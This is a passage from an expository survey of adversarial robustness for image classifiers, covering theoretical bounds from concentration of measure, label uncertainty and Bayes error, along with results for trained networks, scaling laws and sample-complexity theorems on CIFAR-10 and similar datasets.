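| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
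| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, a classifier with about 5% clean error could therefore have a robust accuracy of 93.7%. Mahloujifar and colleagues also matched the size of their region to the clean error of a well-known adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, the network had a robust error of 52.96%, compared with 29.21% for their region. On MNIST, the errors were 10.70% and 8.28%, and they concluded that the network was close to the limit. The half-space estimates two years later no longer supported that conclusion.

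Some error regions hardly grow under ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose a classifier mislabels only the 5% of pictures with the lowest value at one particular pixel. The attacker can lower that value by only 0.031, so only pictures just above the threshold are at risk. If the values at that pixel followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly the spread in CIFAR-10, the region would grow from 5% to 6.4%. Another classifier might instead mislabel the 5% of pictures with the lowest average brightness. If the pixel values were independent, average brightness would have a standard deviation of only 0.0045. An attacker who lowered every value by 0.031 would shift it by seven standard deviations, and could fool this classifier on almost every picture.

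These estimates avoid most of the sampling problem that affects the smallest distance between classes. Whether a new image lies within 8/255 of a fixed half space depends on that image alone, so a share of 6.28% among tens of thousands of held-out images should be close to the share in the full distribution. The result is also evidence that image data does not behave like the example of the two spheres. A region with 5% of all images must contain at least 5% of some class. If every class were concentrated at this radius, expanding the region by 8/255 would cover nearly all of that class, and so about 10% of all images, but it covered only 6.28%.

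Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets. This conclusion is well supported for ℓ∞ attacks at these radii, but the estimates use images without labels, so they cannot detect conflicts between classes.

### Adding human disagreement about labels

An error region chosen without using labels may also be one that no sensible classifier would get wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two Gaussian classes. The error region that grows least under perturbation is a half space at the far end of one class, where inputs are easiest to classify, whereas real classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

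They therefore restricted the search to regions whose images are hard to label. Their data came from CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels from many annotators for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of annotators who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

An image's uncertainty score is 0 when all annotators agree with the official label and 2 when they all agree on a different one. If 60% of annotators call an image officially labeled "cat" a cat and 30% call it a dog, its score is 0.7. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. The images that robust networks misclassify average between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

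Zhang and Evans then required the error region to contain at least 8% of the images and to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For perturbations of 8/255, the best region they found gave a robust accuracy of about 82%, compared with 90% without the label requirement. The best trained network at the time reached 66% with a similar clean error.

The 82% is described as the most robustness one can hope for, but it is less firm than that for two reasons. First, the search is a heuristic, and a better one could find a region that grows less, which would raise the limit. The estimate for CIFAR-10 without labels had already risen from about 82% to 93.7% in this way. Second, the threshold of 0.17 is based on the mistakes of existing networks. A future classifier could make its mistakes elsewhere, and the limit would not apply to one with less than 8% clean error.

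Another of their experiments suggests that ambiguous images account for little of the robust error. They let a robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels. Its robust accuracy was 59.5% on the full test set and 60.4% on the images that were left. The network had failed on most of the ambiguous images, but they made up only about 1.7 of its 40.5 percentage points of robust error. The remaining error came from images on which people mostly agree.

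### A cap from Bayes error

The Bayes error, the lowest possible clean error, is above zero when the same image can have different labels. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that it also limits certified robust accuracy, the share of images on which a classifier is provably robust and correct. Their example of such an image is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. For CIFAR-10, they calculate a limit of 67.49% at a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius. The best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so the limit seems to explain the slow progress.

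They calculate the cap in four steps.

1. They estimate how likely each class is to produce any given picture, using kernel density estimation. This places a small smooth bump at every image of the class and adds up the bumps.
2. They spread each class's distribution evenly over all changes within the radius. In mathematical terms, they convolve it with the attacker's box.
3. They find the best classifier for the spread-out classes.
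4. They count as unavoidable errors all inputs within the radius of that classifier's boundary, and add the share of the remaining inputs that it mislabels.

Zhang and Sun prove that step 2 cannot lower the Bayes error. The resulting error is a valid lower bound on robust error, because an attacker could make any of the random changes within the radius. But if the classes are more than 2ε apart, the bound stays at zero, because spreading each class by ε cannot make them overlap.

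At a radius of ε = 2/255, differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are all far more than 2ε apart, so the images themselves don't make any error unavoidable. The cap of 67.49% must come from the smooth bumps in step 1, which assign probability to pictures between the photographs. With 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, the overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps, and very narrow bumps keep the classes apart. The cap and the measured separation are therefore compatible, but they rest on different guesses about the pictures missing from the dataset.

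Step 4 is also a problem because it evaluates only the classifier from step 3. That classifier is the best against random changes, but another might have fewer inputs near its boundary. Results from trained networks also make the 67.49% cap doubtful. The derivation is meant to cover every classifier, certified or not, yet the network that Zhang and Evans cite resisted attacks on 66% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 and labelled about 92% correctly without an attack. Its robust accuracy at 2/255 must lie between these values, and it almost certainly exceeds 67.49% unless the attacks missed many successful changes.

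In response to the argument from separation, Zhang and Sun point out that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some ambiguity is inevitable, and that annotators disagreed about more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H. Most of these disagreements are tiny, however. If one annotator in fifty chooses another label, the label uncertainty is only 0.04. Zhang and Sun estimate the clean Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at between 3.1% and 5.2%, far below the 25% to 33% implied by the caps. Like hidden objects, this ambiguity also lowers clean accuracy, so it cannot by itself produce a trade-off.

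They also derive a stricter cap, which counts an image as a failure whenever its label is at all uncertain. If 1% of annotators call a photograph of a cat a dog, a classifier that answers "cat" fails completely on that photograph under this cap, but would be right 99% of the time under the usual definition of robust accuracy.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) examines a weaker requirement that lets a classifier fail on a small share of the changes around each image. Bayes error still sets a limit, but this limit equals the one for full robustness within a much smaller radius.

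### Classes that occupy little of the space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, explain how a distribution can avoid the limits on robustness that follow from concentration of measure. They call a distribution "concentrated" if nearly all its probability lies in a region of very small volume. This is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, so "localized" is a clearer word.

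Robustness provably requires localization, meaning that if a classifier has low robust error, most images of at least one class must lie in a region of very small volume. If a classifier is robust on an image to ℓ2 changes of size ε, the image must lie at least ε inside the region with its label. Cutting a layer of thickness ε off a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume. For example, a 3,072-dimensional ball loses all but about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume when its radius shrinks by 1%. If the classifier's robust error is at most δ, at least one class must have a fraction 1 − δ of its images in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions.

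Localization does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that each class has a region containing at least a share 1 − δ of its images, and that at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ. When δ = γ = 0, this is the argument from separation. When δ = 1% and γ = 2%, a robust accuracy of 97% is possible even if the classes come close or overlap.

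One of their examples has two thin sheets crossing at right angles in a cube with sides of length 2, with one class on each sheet. The classes meet where the sheets cross, so the distance between them is zero. But only inputs near the crossing are at risk, so the robust error is at most about 2ε, or about 6% at ε = 0.031.

Pal and colleagues also show where the limit of Shafahi and colleagues fails. For two classes on a sphere, the limit states that the share of the smaller class with an adversarial example within ε is at least

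1 − αβ · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2),

where α is the highest density of that class and β depends only on n. If the class is evenly spread over the sphere, α is small and the limit is severe. As α grows, the expression falls below zero and no longer implies anything. Ignoring β, with n = 3,072 and ε = 0.084, this happens when the density exceeds that of an even spread by a factor of about 50,000. A class in which 16 of the 3,072 coordinates are always positive already has such a density, because it occupies only 1/65,536 of the sphere. This does not make the class robust, but the formula can no longer prove that it is vulnerable.

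Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not contradict the earlier limits, which hold when the data are spread out enough. They do not provide a general method for finding the robust classifier.

### Optimal classifiers on synthetic images

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs or can compute the Bayes classifier for them. Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by building realistic image datasets from distributions they chose. They could then compute the Bayes classifier efficiently and derive conditions under which it is provably robust, even in high dimensions.

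Their models are mixtures of Gaussian distributions whose components each vary mainly along a few directions. An example with two features shows why the Bayes-optimal classifier may or may not be robust on such data. Suppose the first feature averages 0.001 for cats and −0.001 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, and the second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Bayes classifier relies almost entirely on the first feature and makes nearly no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker with ε = 0.031 can always fool it. A classifier that uses only the second feature has a clean error of 2.3% and a robust error of 4.6%. Without the first feature, the Bayes classifier would be robust.

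The example also shows that even if the Bayes classifier is vulnerable, a robust classifier may still exist with slightly lower clean accuracy. If the Bayes classifier is itself robust, robustness need not reduce accuracy.

Richardson and Weiss found that convolutional neural networks, the usual type for images, learned vulnerable classifiers even on datasets whose Bayes classifier was robust. The data cannot be the cause of the networks' vulnerability on these datasets. Support vector machines with a radial kernel, which classify an input by its distance to selected training examples, consistently learned a robust classifier from the same data. Richardson and Weiss saw the same trend with real images, but the evidence there is weaker because the Bayes classifier is unknown.

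*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) used the same kind of mixture to generate handwritten digits and studied how often inputs lie close to the Bayes classifier's boundary. Its theory suggests that the trade-off becomes milder when the data have few independent directions of variation.

### Whether image classes fill their space

The two sides differ mainly in what they assume about how the data are distributed. The limits from concentration of measure depend on data being spread over a high-dimensional space without large gaps or sharp peaks in density, while the replies depend on classes that occupy a thin part of the space and are mostly separated from each other.

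Even on the sphere, the size of the change an attacker needs depends heavily on the number of independent directions. With 3,072 axes, an attacker needs a change of 0.084 to move 99% of the points into a cap covering 1% of the sphere. With 20 axes, the estimated dimension of a CIFAR-10 class, the attacker needs about 1.0, which is not much less than the typical distance between two points. The vulnerability of images therefore depends on how many ways they actually vary and how far a change in each of these ways moves the picture, not just on the number of pixels.

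When classes are thin, an attacker can move an image off the region where data occur, and a classifier that is perfect on the data can give arbitrary answers there. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples (altered inputs that it labels incorrectly) if the data fill the whole domain. If the data leave part of the domain empty, a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples, because the data don't determine its answers in the empty part. The empty regions that make room for a robust boundary therefore also allow an ordinary classifier to put its boundary in the wrong place.

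## What trained networks achieve

### Networks trained on the test images

Yang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on data that included the test images, then attacked the networks on those images. The table gives the results.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test images wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 2 of 10,000 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 100.00% | 99.90% | 26 of 26,032 |
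| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 1 of 10,000 |

They concluded that neural networks can implement the kind of classifier that the theorem guarantees exists. This holds for these particular images but not necessarily for new ones, since a robust fit exists even when CIFAR-10 images are given random labels.

Prach and Lampert obtained a similar result with a mathematical guarantee in place of an attack. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, in which no layer can increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. Changing the input by ε therefore alters the difference between two class scores by at most √2 · ε, so the label is certified if the top score leads every other by more than that. One of their networks reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. It did much worse on test images at every radius. Network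 size therefore did not limit its test accuracy, although they expect that much larger datasets would also need larger networks.

### Training methods on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues also compared six training methods without giving the networks any test images. Besides standard and adversarial training, they used four others, which work as follows:

- Gradient regularization penalises a steep change in the error around each training image.
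- Locally linear regularization penalises an error that curves within the attack radius.
- Robust self-training adds the error on unaltered images to λ times the error on adversarially altered ones.
- TRADES adds to the error on unaltered images β times the difference between the network's outputs for the unaltered and the altered version.

The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031 and, in one column, robust accuracy on the training images. The last column gives smoothness figures, which are explained below.

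| Method | Clean | Robust | Robust, stronger attack | Robust, training images | Empirical Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.81% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 425.71 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74% | 21.32% | 19.15% | 25.26% | 28.53 |
| Locally linear regularization | 91.44% | 22.05% | 14.58% | 26.55% | 94.68 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.87% | 41.75% | 40.06% | 85.29% | 23.80 |
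| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 42.11% | 93.45% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 42.22% | 88.26% | 28.01 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 44.53% | 94.30% | 22.42 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 46.05% | 91.23% | 13.05 |

The adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on its training images, with a clean accuracy of 99.84% and a robust accuracy of 93.45%. On test images, its robust accuracy was 49.94 points lower and its clean accuracy 16.33 points lower, whereas clean accuracy fell by only 6.19 points with standard training. Most of the trade-off appears only on new images, which supports Yang and colleagues' view that robust networks generalise badly. The two regularization methods fail for a different reason, since their networks are not robust even on the training images.

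The trade-off is milder on the other datasets. On MNIST, a larger network trained with TRADES at β = 6 reached 99.59% clean and 98.73% robust accuracy, compared with 99.51% clean accuracy for the same network under standard training. On Restricted ImageNet, where the radius is only 0.005, TRADES at β = 3 lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raised robust accuracy from 7.89% to 82.28%. On SVHN, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points and reached 54.17% robust accuracy.

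Adversarial training lost less clean accuracy and gained more robustness on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, even though the closest SVHN images from different classes are only 1.5 times 2ε apart, compared with 3.4 times in CIFAR-10. This is surprising if one expects a wider gap between classes to make robust training easier.

### Smoothness and the reviewers' objections

The theorem derives its robust classifier from a function that changes slowly near each image. To see whether trained networks have this property, Yang and colleagues estimated an empirical Lipschitz constant,

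(1/n) Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖∞,

where the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of the test image xᵢ. For each test image, a program searches for the nearby image that changes the network's outputs most in relation to the change in pixels. The numerator adds up the changes in all outputs, one per class. If a pixel change of 0.02 moves the ten outputs by a total of 0.5, for example, the ratio is 25. The constant is the average of the largest ratios found, and it is an underestimate if the search misses a larger one.

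On CIFAR-10, standard training gave a local Lipschitz constant of 426, and the three most robust methods gave constants between 13 and 28. Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness correlates with smoothness, with diminishing returns. Raising β in TRADES keeps lowering the constant but sometimes also lowers test accuracy.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper found the link between lower local Lipschitz constants and higher robust accuracy uneven. On the smaller MNIST network, TRADES at β = 6 had the lowest constant, 2.87, but its robust accuracy was 93.68%, compared with 97.21% for adversarial training, which had a constant of 8.84. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES at β = 1 and robust self-training at λ = 1 had constants of 2,145 and 355 but almost the same robust accuracy, 79.90% and 79.69%. The mismatch was even clearer on CIFAR-10, where gradient regularization and TRADES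 at β = 1 had nearly equal constants but TRADES had twice the robust accuracy.

These exceptions are consistent with the theorem, which requires the correct class to lead by 2 in score as well as a limit on steepness. A function that gives every image the same scores has a constant of 0 but cannot classify. The smaller MNIST network may have become too smooth to give the correct class enough of a lead, since its clean accuracy, 97.54%, was also the lowest of all the methods. The constant alone is therefore a poor guide to robustness among networks that are already fairly smooth.

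Another reviewer objected that the main attack was too weak. It takes ten steps, each a fifth of the radius, and may miss changes that a longer search would find. The paper's appendix repeats the experiments with a multi-targeted attack, which searches separately for a change towards each wrong class, with 20 steps per class. This attack lowered the robust accuracy of most networks by a few points. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the robust accuracy of locally linear regularization by more than seven points, but the three most robust methods stayed ahead. After reading the appendix, the reviewer accepted that the attack was strong enough. The exceptions to the link with smoothness remained. On the smaller MNIST network, TRADES at β = 6 reached 93.54% under the stronger attack and adversarial training reached 97.23%.

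The same reviewer still thought the discussion of generalization was weak and asked for a comparison with early stopping, which ends training before the network starts to overfit. Earlier work found that early stopping somewhat reduces overfitting in adversarial training, so some of the gap in performance between training and test images may come from training for too long.

### Dropout

Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on just a few of them.

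| CIFAR-10 | Clean, without → with dropout | Robust, without → with dropout | Robust generalization gap, without → with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.51% → 85.20% | 43.51% → 43.07% | 49.94 → 44.05 points |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.87% → 85.49% | 41.75% → 40.24% | 43.54 → 33.07 points |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% → 86.43% | 46.63% → 49.01% | 47.67 → 35.03 points |
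| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% → 84.69% | 48.58% → 52.32% | 42.65 → 26.49 points |

Clean accuracy rose in every case, but robust accuracy rose only with TRADES. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images narrowed mainly because robust accuracy fell on the training images, so the smaller gap overstates the benefit. For TRADES at β = 6, the gap shrank by 16.2 points, of which 3.7 came from higher robust accuracy on test images and 12.4 from lower robust accuracy on training images.

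Dropout helped more on SVHN. With it, robust self-training reached 95.19% clean accuracy, 1.5 points below standard training with dropout, and 55.22% robust accuracy. TRADES at β = 3 reached 94.10% and 62.41%. These gains show that an ordinary change in training can improve both accuracies at once, so the original figures were not a fixed limit. None of the networks came close to the near-perfect accuracy that the separation argument implies is possible, and one reviewer complained that the paper offers no method that achieves it.

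### More training images

Prach and Lampert tested whether the shortage of training images explains the poor robustness on new images. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For smaller subsets, they increased the number of passes through the data proportionally, so every network received the same amount of computation.

On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. Together, the results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST suggest that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the number of training images grows. With very few images, accuracy stays near the level of guessing, as on CIFAR-100. It then rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, and flattens as it approaches 100%, as on MNIST. More computation on the same images helped much less, and its benefit soon levelled off. After long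 training, networks with convolutional layers, which build in assumptions suited to images, did no better than networks without them.

These figures are for ℓ2 changes of up to ε = 36/255, or about 0.14. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 2.83 apart in ℓ2 distance, which is ten times 2ε. Yet the networks trained on the full training set reached only about 62% certified robust accuracy, which is a lower bound on their robust accuracy.

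The trend continued when Prach and Lampert added up to a million CIFAR-like images from a diffusion model (a program that makes pictures by removing noise step by step), although the gains shrank unless the network also grew. The best 1-Lipschitz network they cite used a million generated images and reached 78.1%. At 5 points per doubling, that many extra images would have raised 62% to about 84%. That network also had a better training setup, so the extra data account for only part of its lead over 62%.

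Prach and Lampert suggest that a network does better on a test image the closer the nearest training image is. With n training images and data of intrinsic dimension d, this distance shrinks like n^(−1/d), so slowly for large d that it looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n. From the CIFAR-10 distances, they estimate that d is about 28. A nearest-neighbour classifier would then need at least 10³¹ training images before a typical test image had one within an ℓ2 distance of about 1. Networks use data far better than that classifier, but Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks also seemed to do better on test images with a close training image.

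### Directions that only ordinary networks can use

An ordinary network needs fewer images partly because it can use information that an attacker can easily erase. Prach and Lampert looked for such information with principal component analysis, which finds directions in pixel space, called components, and ranks them by how much the images vary along them. They removed some of CIFAR-10's 3,072 components from every image and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what was left.

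| Components kept | Share of the variance | Clean test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust test accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| all | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can use them to label 85% of test images correctly. A robust network does no better than guessing with the same components, because the images differ so little in these directions that an attacker can overwrite the differences. The last 1,024 components hold 0.02% of the variance, and an ordinary network still reaches 39% clean accuracy with them.

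The first 16 components vary so much that a robust network can correctly classify 64% of the training images with a certificate, but only 31% of the test images. Adding components 513 to 3,072 to the first 16 doubles an ordinary network's clean accuracy but raises certified accuracy by only 4 points.

Small-variance directions alone are enough for high clean accuracy, but the table also shows that they are hardly necessary. Removing components 513 to 3,072 lowers accuracy only from 94% to 91%, so a robust classifier that had to ignore just these directions would lose about 3 points of clean accuracy.

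Actual robust networks lose much more clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained one network design with different settings of its loss function. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified robustness, another gave 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy, and none gave both high clean and high certified accuracy. Components 1 to 512 may contain other easily erased information, which would explain some of the remaining 13 points of lost accuracy. The rest probably comes from the shortage of data.

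### Scaling laws and the best results on CIFAR-10

Generated images made it possible to test the effect of data on a far larger scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images,

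L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The formula predicted which combination of network and dataset gives the best result for a given amount of computation. One network chosen this way reached 71.59% robust accuracy with 79 million parameters. The previous record holder reached about 1 point less with 267 million parameters and the same amount of computation. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network to 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. That run used 500 million training samples and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

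Extrapolating the formula, they also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited generated images as good as real ones. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Based on a small study with people, they attributed the remaining 10% to attacked images that no longer show their original class.

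The compute estimate extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the largest run and assumes that the training method stays the same. The study covers one family of networks and one training loss, so a better method could change every constant in the formula. The level of the plateau depends on E, which is 0.48 in one version of the fit and 0.52 in another. The plateau does not rule out a better classifier for the same test images, since the network that Yang and colleagues trained on those images had a robust accuracy of 99.99%, though against a weaker attack.

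The 2024 record still seems to stand. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) lists Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Their network has 10 points more clean accuracy and 30 points more robust accuracy than the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues, even though AutoAttack is a stronger test than the one Yang and colleagues used. The loss of clean accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured in 2020 was therefore larger than that level of robustness requires.

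Ordinary networks have improved as well. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with a reference network that has a clean accuracy of 99.44% on CIFAR-10, almost 6 points more than the record holder. The robust networks it compares on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have clean accuracies of 82% to 94% and robust accuracies of 27% to 64%. Their clean accuracy is also substantially lower than that of ordinarily trained networks of the same design.

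For ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, robust networks lose less clean accuracy than for any other attack in the benchmark, and some have about the same clean accuracy as the reference. Here too, class separation does not predict how much accuracy is lost. The closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are 2.8 times 2ε apart for this attack and 3.4 times 2ε apart for the ℓ∞ attack, where robust networks lose much more clean accuracy.

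Wang tried to improve a network's last layer, which usually multiplies the image's internal representation by a list of weights for each class and picks the class with the largest product. Wang found that instead picking the class whose typical representation is closest in ℓ2 distance makes a network less sensitive to attacks, even without adversarial training, but also less able to tell classes apart. A layer that combines the two rules raised the robust accuracy of several leading networks after brief additional training.

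This result needs independent testing because the new layer makes abrupt choices that can mislead standard attacks. Wang designed an attack to avoid this problem, but defences that interfere with attacks in this way are easy to overrate.

### The images that a network confidently assigns to a class

Accuracy is measured on real images and their close neighbours. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the rest of pixel space. For each class, they considered every input that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they started from random noise and changed it step by step until the network's confidence in the class passed 90%.

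They measured the dimension of these samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal component. If ten components have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbour. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than 1.1 times the first with probability 1.1⁻ᵈ, which is 15% for d = 20 and practically zero for d = 500.

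| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs a standard network confidently assigns to one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Inputs the most robust networks confidently assign to one class | about 250 | about 150 |

The paper's main comparison is between 20 dimensions for natural classes and 3,060 of 3,072 for the network's classes, but the two numbers come from different measures. The gap is very large in both, a factor of about 300 in one and at least 25 in the other. Almost all the sampled inputs look like noise to people.

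The high participation ratio is partly a result of the sampling method. Uniform random noise has a participation ratio of almost 3,072, and if a slight change to the noise is enough to make a network confident, the samples keep nearly all of it. The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly shows that almost every noise image is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as "cat". This is still relevant to attacks, because natural images were only slightly closer to these confident regions than noise was, and the two distances varied together across networks.

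Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to about 74%. The more robust networks had regions of lower dimension, although they weren't trained for this. Regions of lower dimension were also farther from random noise, with a squared ℓ2 distance of about 600 for the lowest dimensions and almost zero for the highest. Short paths from the noise preserve its dimension, so the distance result is partly a restatement of the dimension result.

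A network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for horse, dog and deer had ratios between 80 and 140, and some of their samples were recognisable animals.

The fixed confidence threshold may also contribute to the correlation. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of only 60% to 70%, whereas standard networks often give 95% or more. A 90% threshold makes the robust network's region smaller because it excludes most natural images for a robust network but includes most for a standard one. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks whose gradients are hidden from an attacker, and their sampling failed for one class in each of two networks.

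They conclude that robustness requires reducing these regions to about the dimension of natural classes. The correlation is consistent with this, but a robust classifier does not strictly need such low-dimensional regions. The classifier in the theorem also labels every noise image, which does not affect its robustness near real photographs.

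## Why a robust classifier may exist and still be out of reach of training

The best network on CIFAR-10 is 26 percentage points short of the perfect robust accuracy that separated classes would allow. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier exists for separated classes, but their construction uses every image in each class. A training method has only a sample of images, a network of limited size and limited computing time. For each of these limits, theorists have constructed tasks where it alone prevents robust learning, even though a robust classifier exists.

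### Too few examples

Prach and Lampert's "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns tasks whose inputs have d features. The first d − 1 features are large, each +1 or −1 at random, and a rule φ assigns a label of +1 or −1 to every combination of them. The last feature is δ times the label, where δ is tiny, such as 0.001.

With two large features, φ is a list of four labels, so there are 16 possible rules. With 22 large features, φ is a list of 4.2 million labels, so there are 2 to the power of 4.2 million possible rules. The theorem concerns the average over all possible rules.

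- **Clean accuracy is easy.** The sign of the last feature is the label, so a linear classifier that uses only this feature is always right.
- **A perfect robust classifier exists.** It rounds each large feature to +1 or −1 and looks up the label in φ. Two inputs with different labels differ in at least one large feature, so they are at least 2 apart, and no change smaller than 1 affects the rounding.
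- **No method can learn it from the sample.** An attacker can set the last feature to 0 with a change of only δ, after which the classifier has to know φ. The examples reveal φ only for the combinations that occur in them. For every other combination both labels are equally likely, so any learner is right half the time.

Prach and Lampert choose d to be seven more than the base-2 logarithm of the sample size n, rounded up. For n = 50,000 this gives d = 23. The sample then contains at most 1.2% of the 4.2 million combinations, and average robust accuracy cannot exceed 50.6%. The general bound is 51%. Because the bound applies to the average over rules, every learning method has at least one rule on which its robust accuracy stays below 51%.

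The next table shows the best average robust accuracy with 22 large features. A learner reaches it by memorising the combinations it has seen and guessing the others.

| Examples | Best average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50.6% |
| 100,000 | 51.2% |
| 1 million | 60.6% |
| 5 million | 84.8% |
| 20 million | 99.6% |

Each additional large feature doubles the number of examples needed. Earlier work had found a much smaller gap for two Gaussian classes, where a single example can be enough to train an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs on the order of √d examples, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.

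### How many examples are enough

Prach and Lampert also proved an upper bound. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1 in each of d features, and some classifier is perfectly robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to δ. Then 37⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ random training examples are enough for the nearest-neighbour classifier to reach an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius δ/2. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

The proof has two steps.

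1. Differently labelled inputs are at least 2δ apart, because a classifier is robust on both. Suppose a test input has a training example of its own class less than δ away. After an attack of δ/2, that example is still less than 1.5δ away, and every example of another class is at least 1.5δ away. The label is therefore correct.
2. Divide the space into ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ boxes with sides of at most δ. A test input fails only if its box contains no training example. The chance of this is at most the number of boxes divided by e·n, which is just under 1% when n is 37 times the number of boxes.

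In CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between classes, δ, is 27/255, so ⌈1/δ⌉ is 10. If that distance held for the complete classes, 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images would be enough for the theorem to guarantee 99% robust accuracy at radius 0.053. For the usual radius of 8/255, the same argument uses only seven boxes along each axis, but it still gives a bound of about 10²⁵⁹⁸ images. This upper bound and the lower bound are both exponential in d but do not otherwise match. For ℓ2 attacks, Prach and Lampert's bound is even larger.

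Bubeck and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a robust classifier needs relatively few examples if it exists. They assume that the learner has a list F of candidate classifiers, one of which has a robust error of at most δ (here an error rate, not a distance). The learner picks the candidate with the lowest robust error on the sample. To get within δ′ of the best error, it needs a number of examples of order

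(δ + δ′)/δ′² · log|F|,

where |F| is the number of candidates. With 2³⁰⁷² candidates, a perfect one among them and an allowed error of 1%, this is about 200,000 examples, leaving out the constant.

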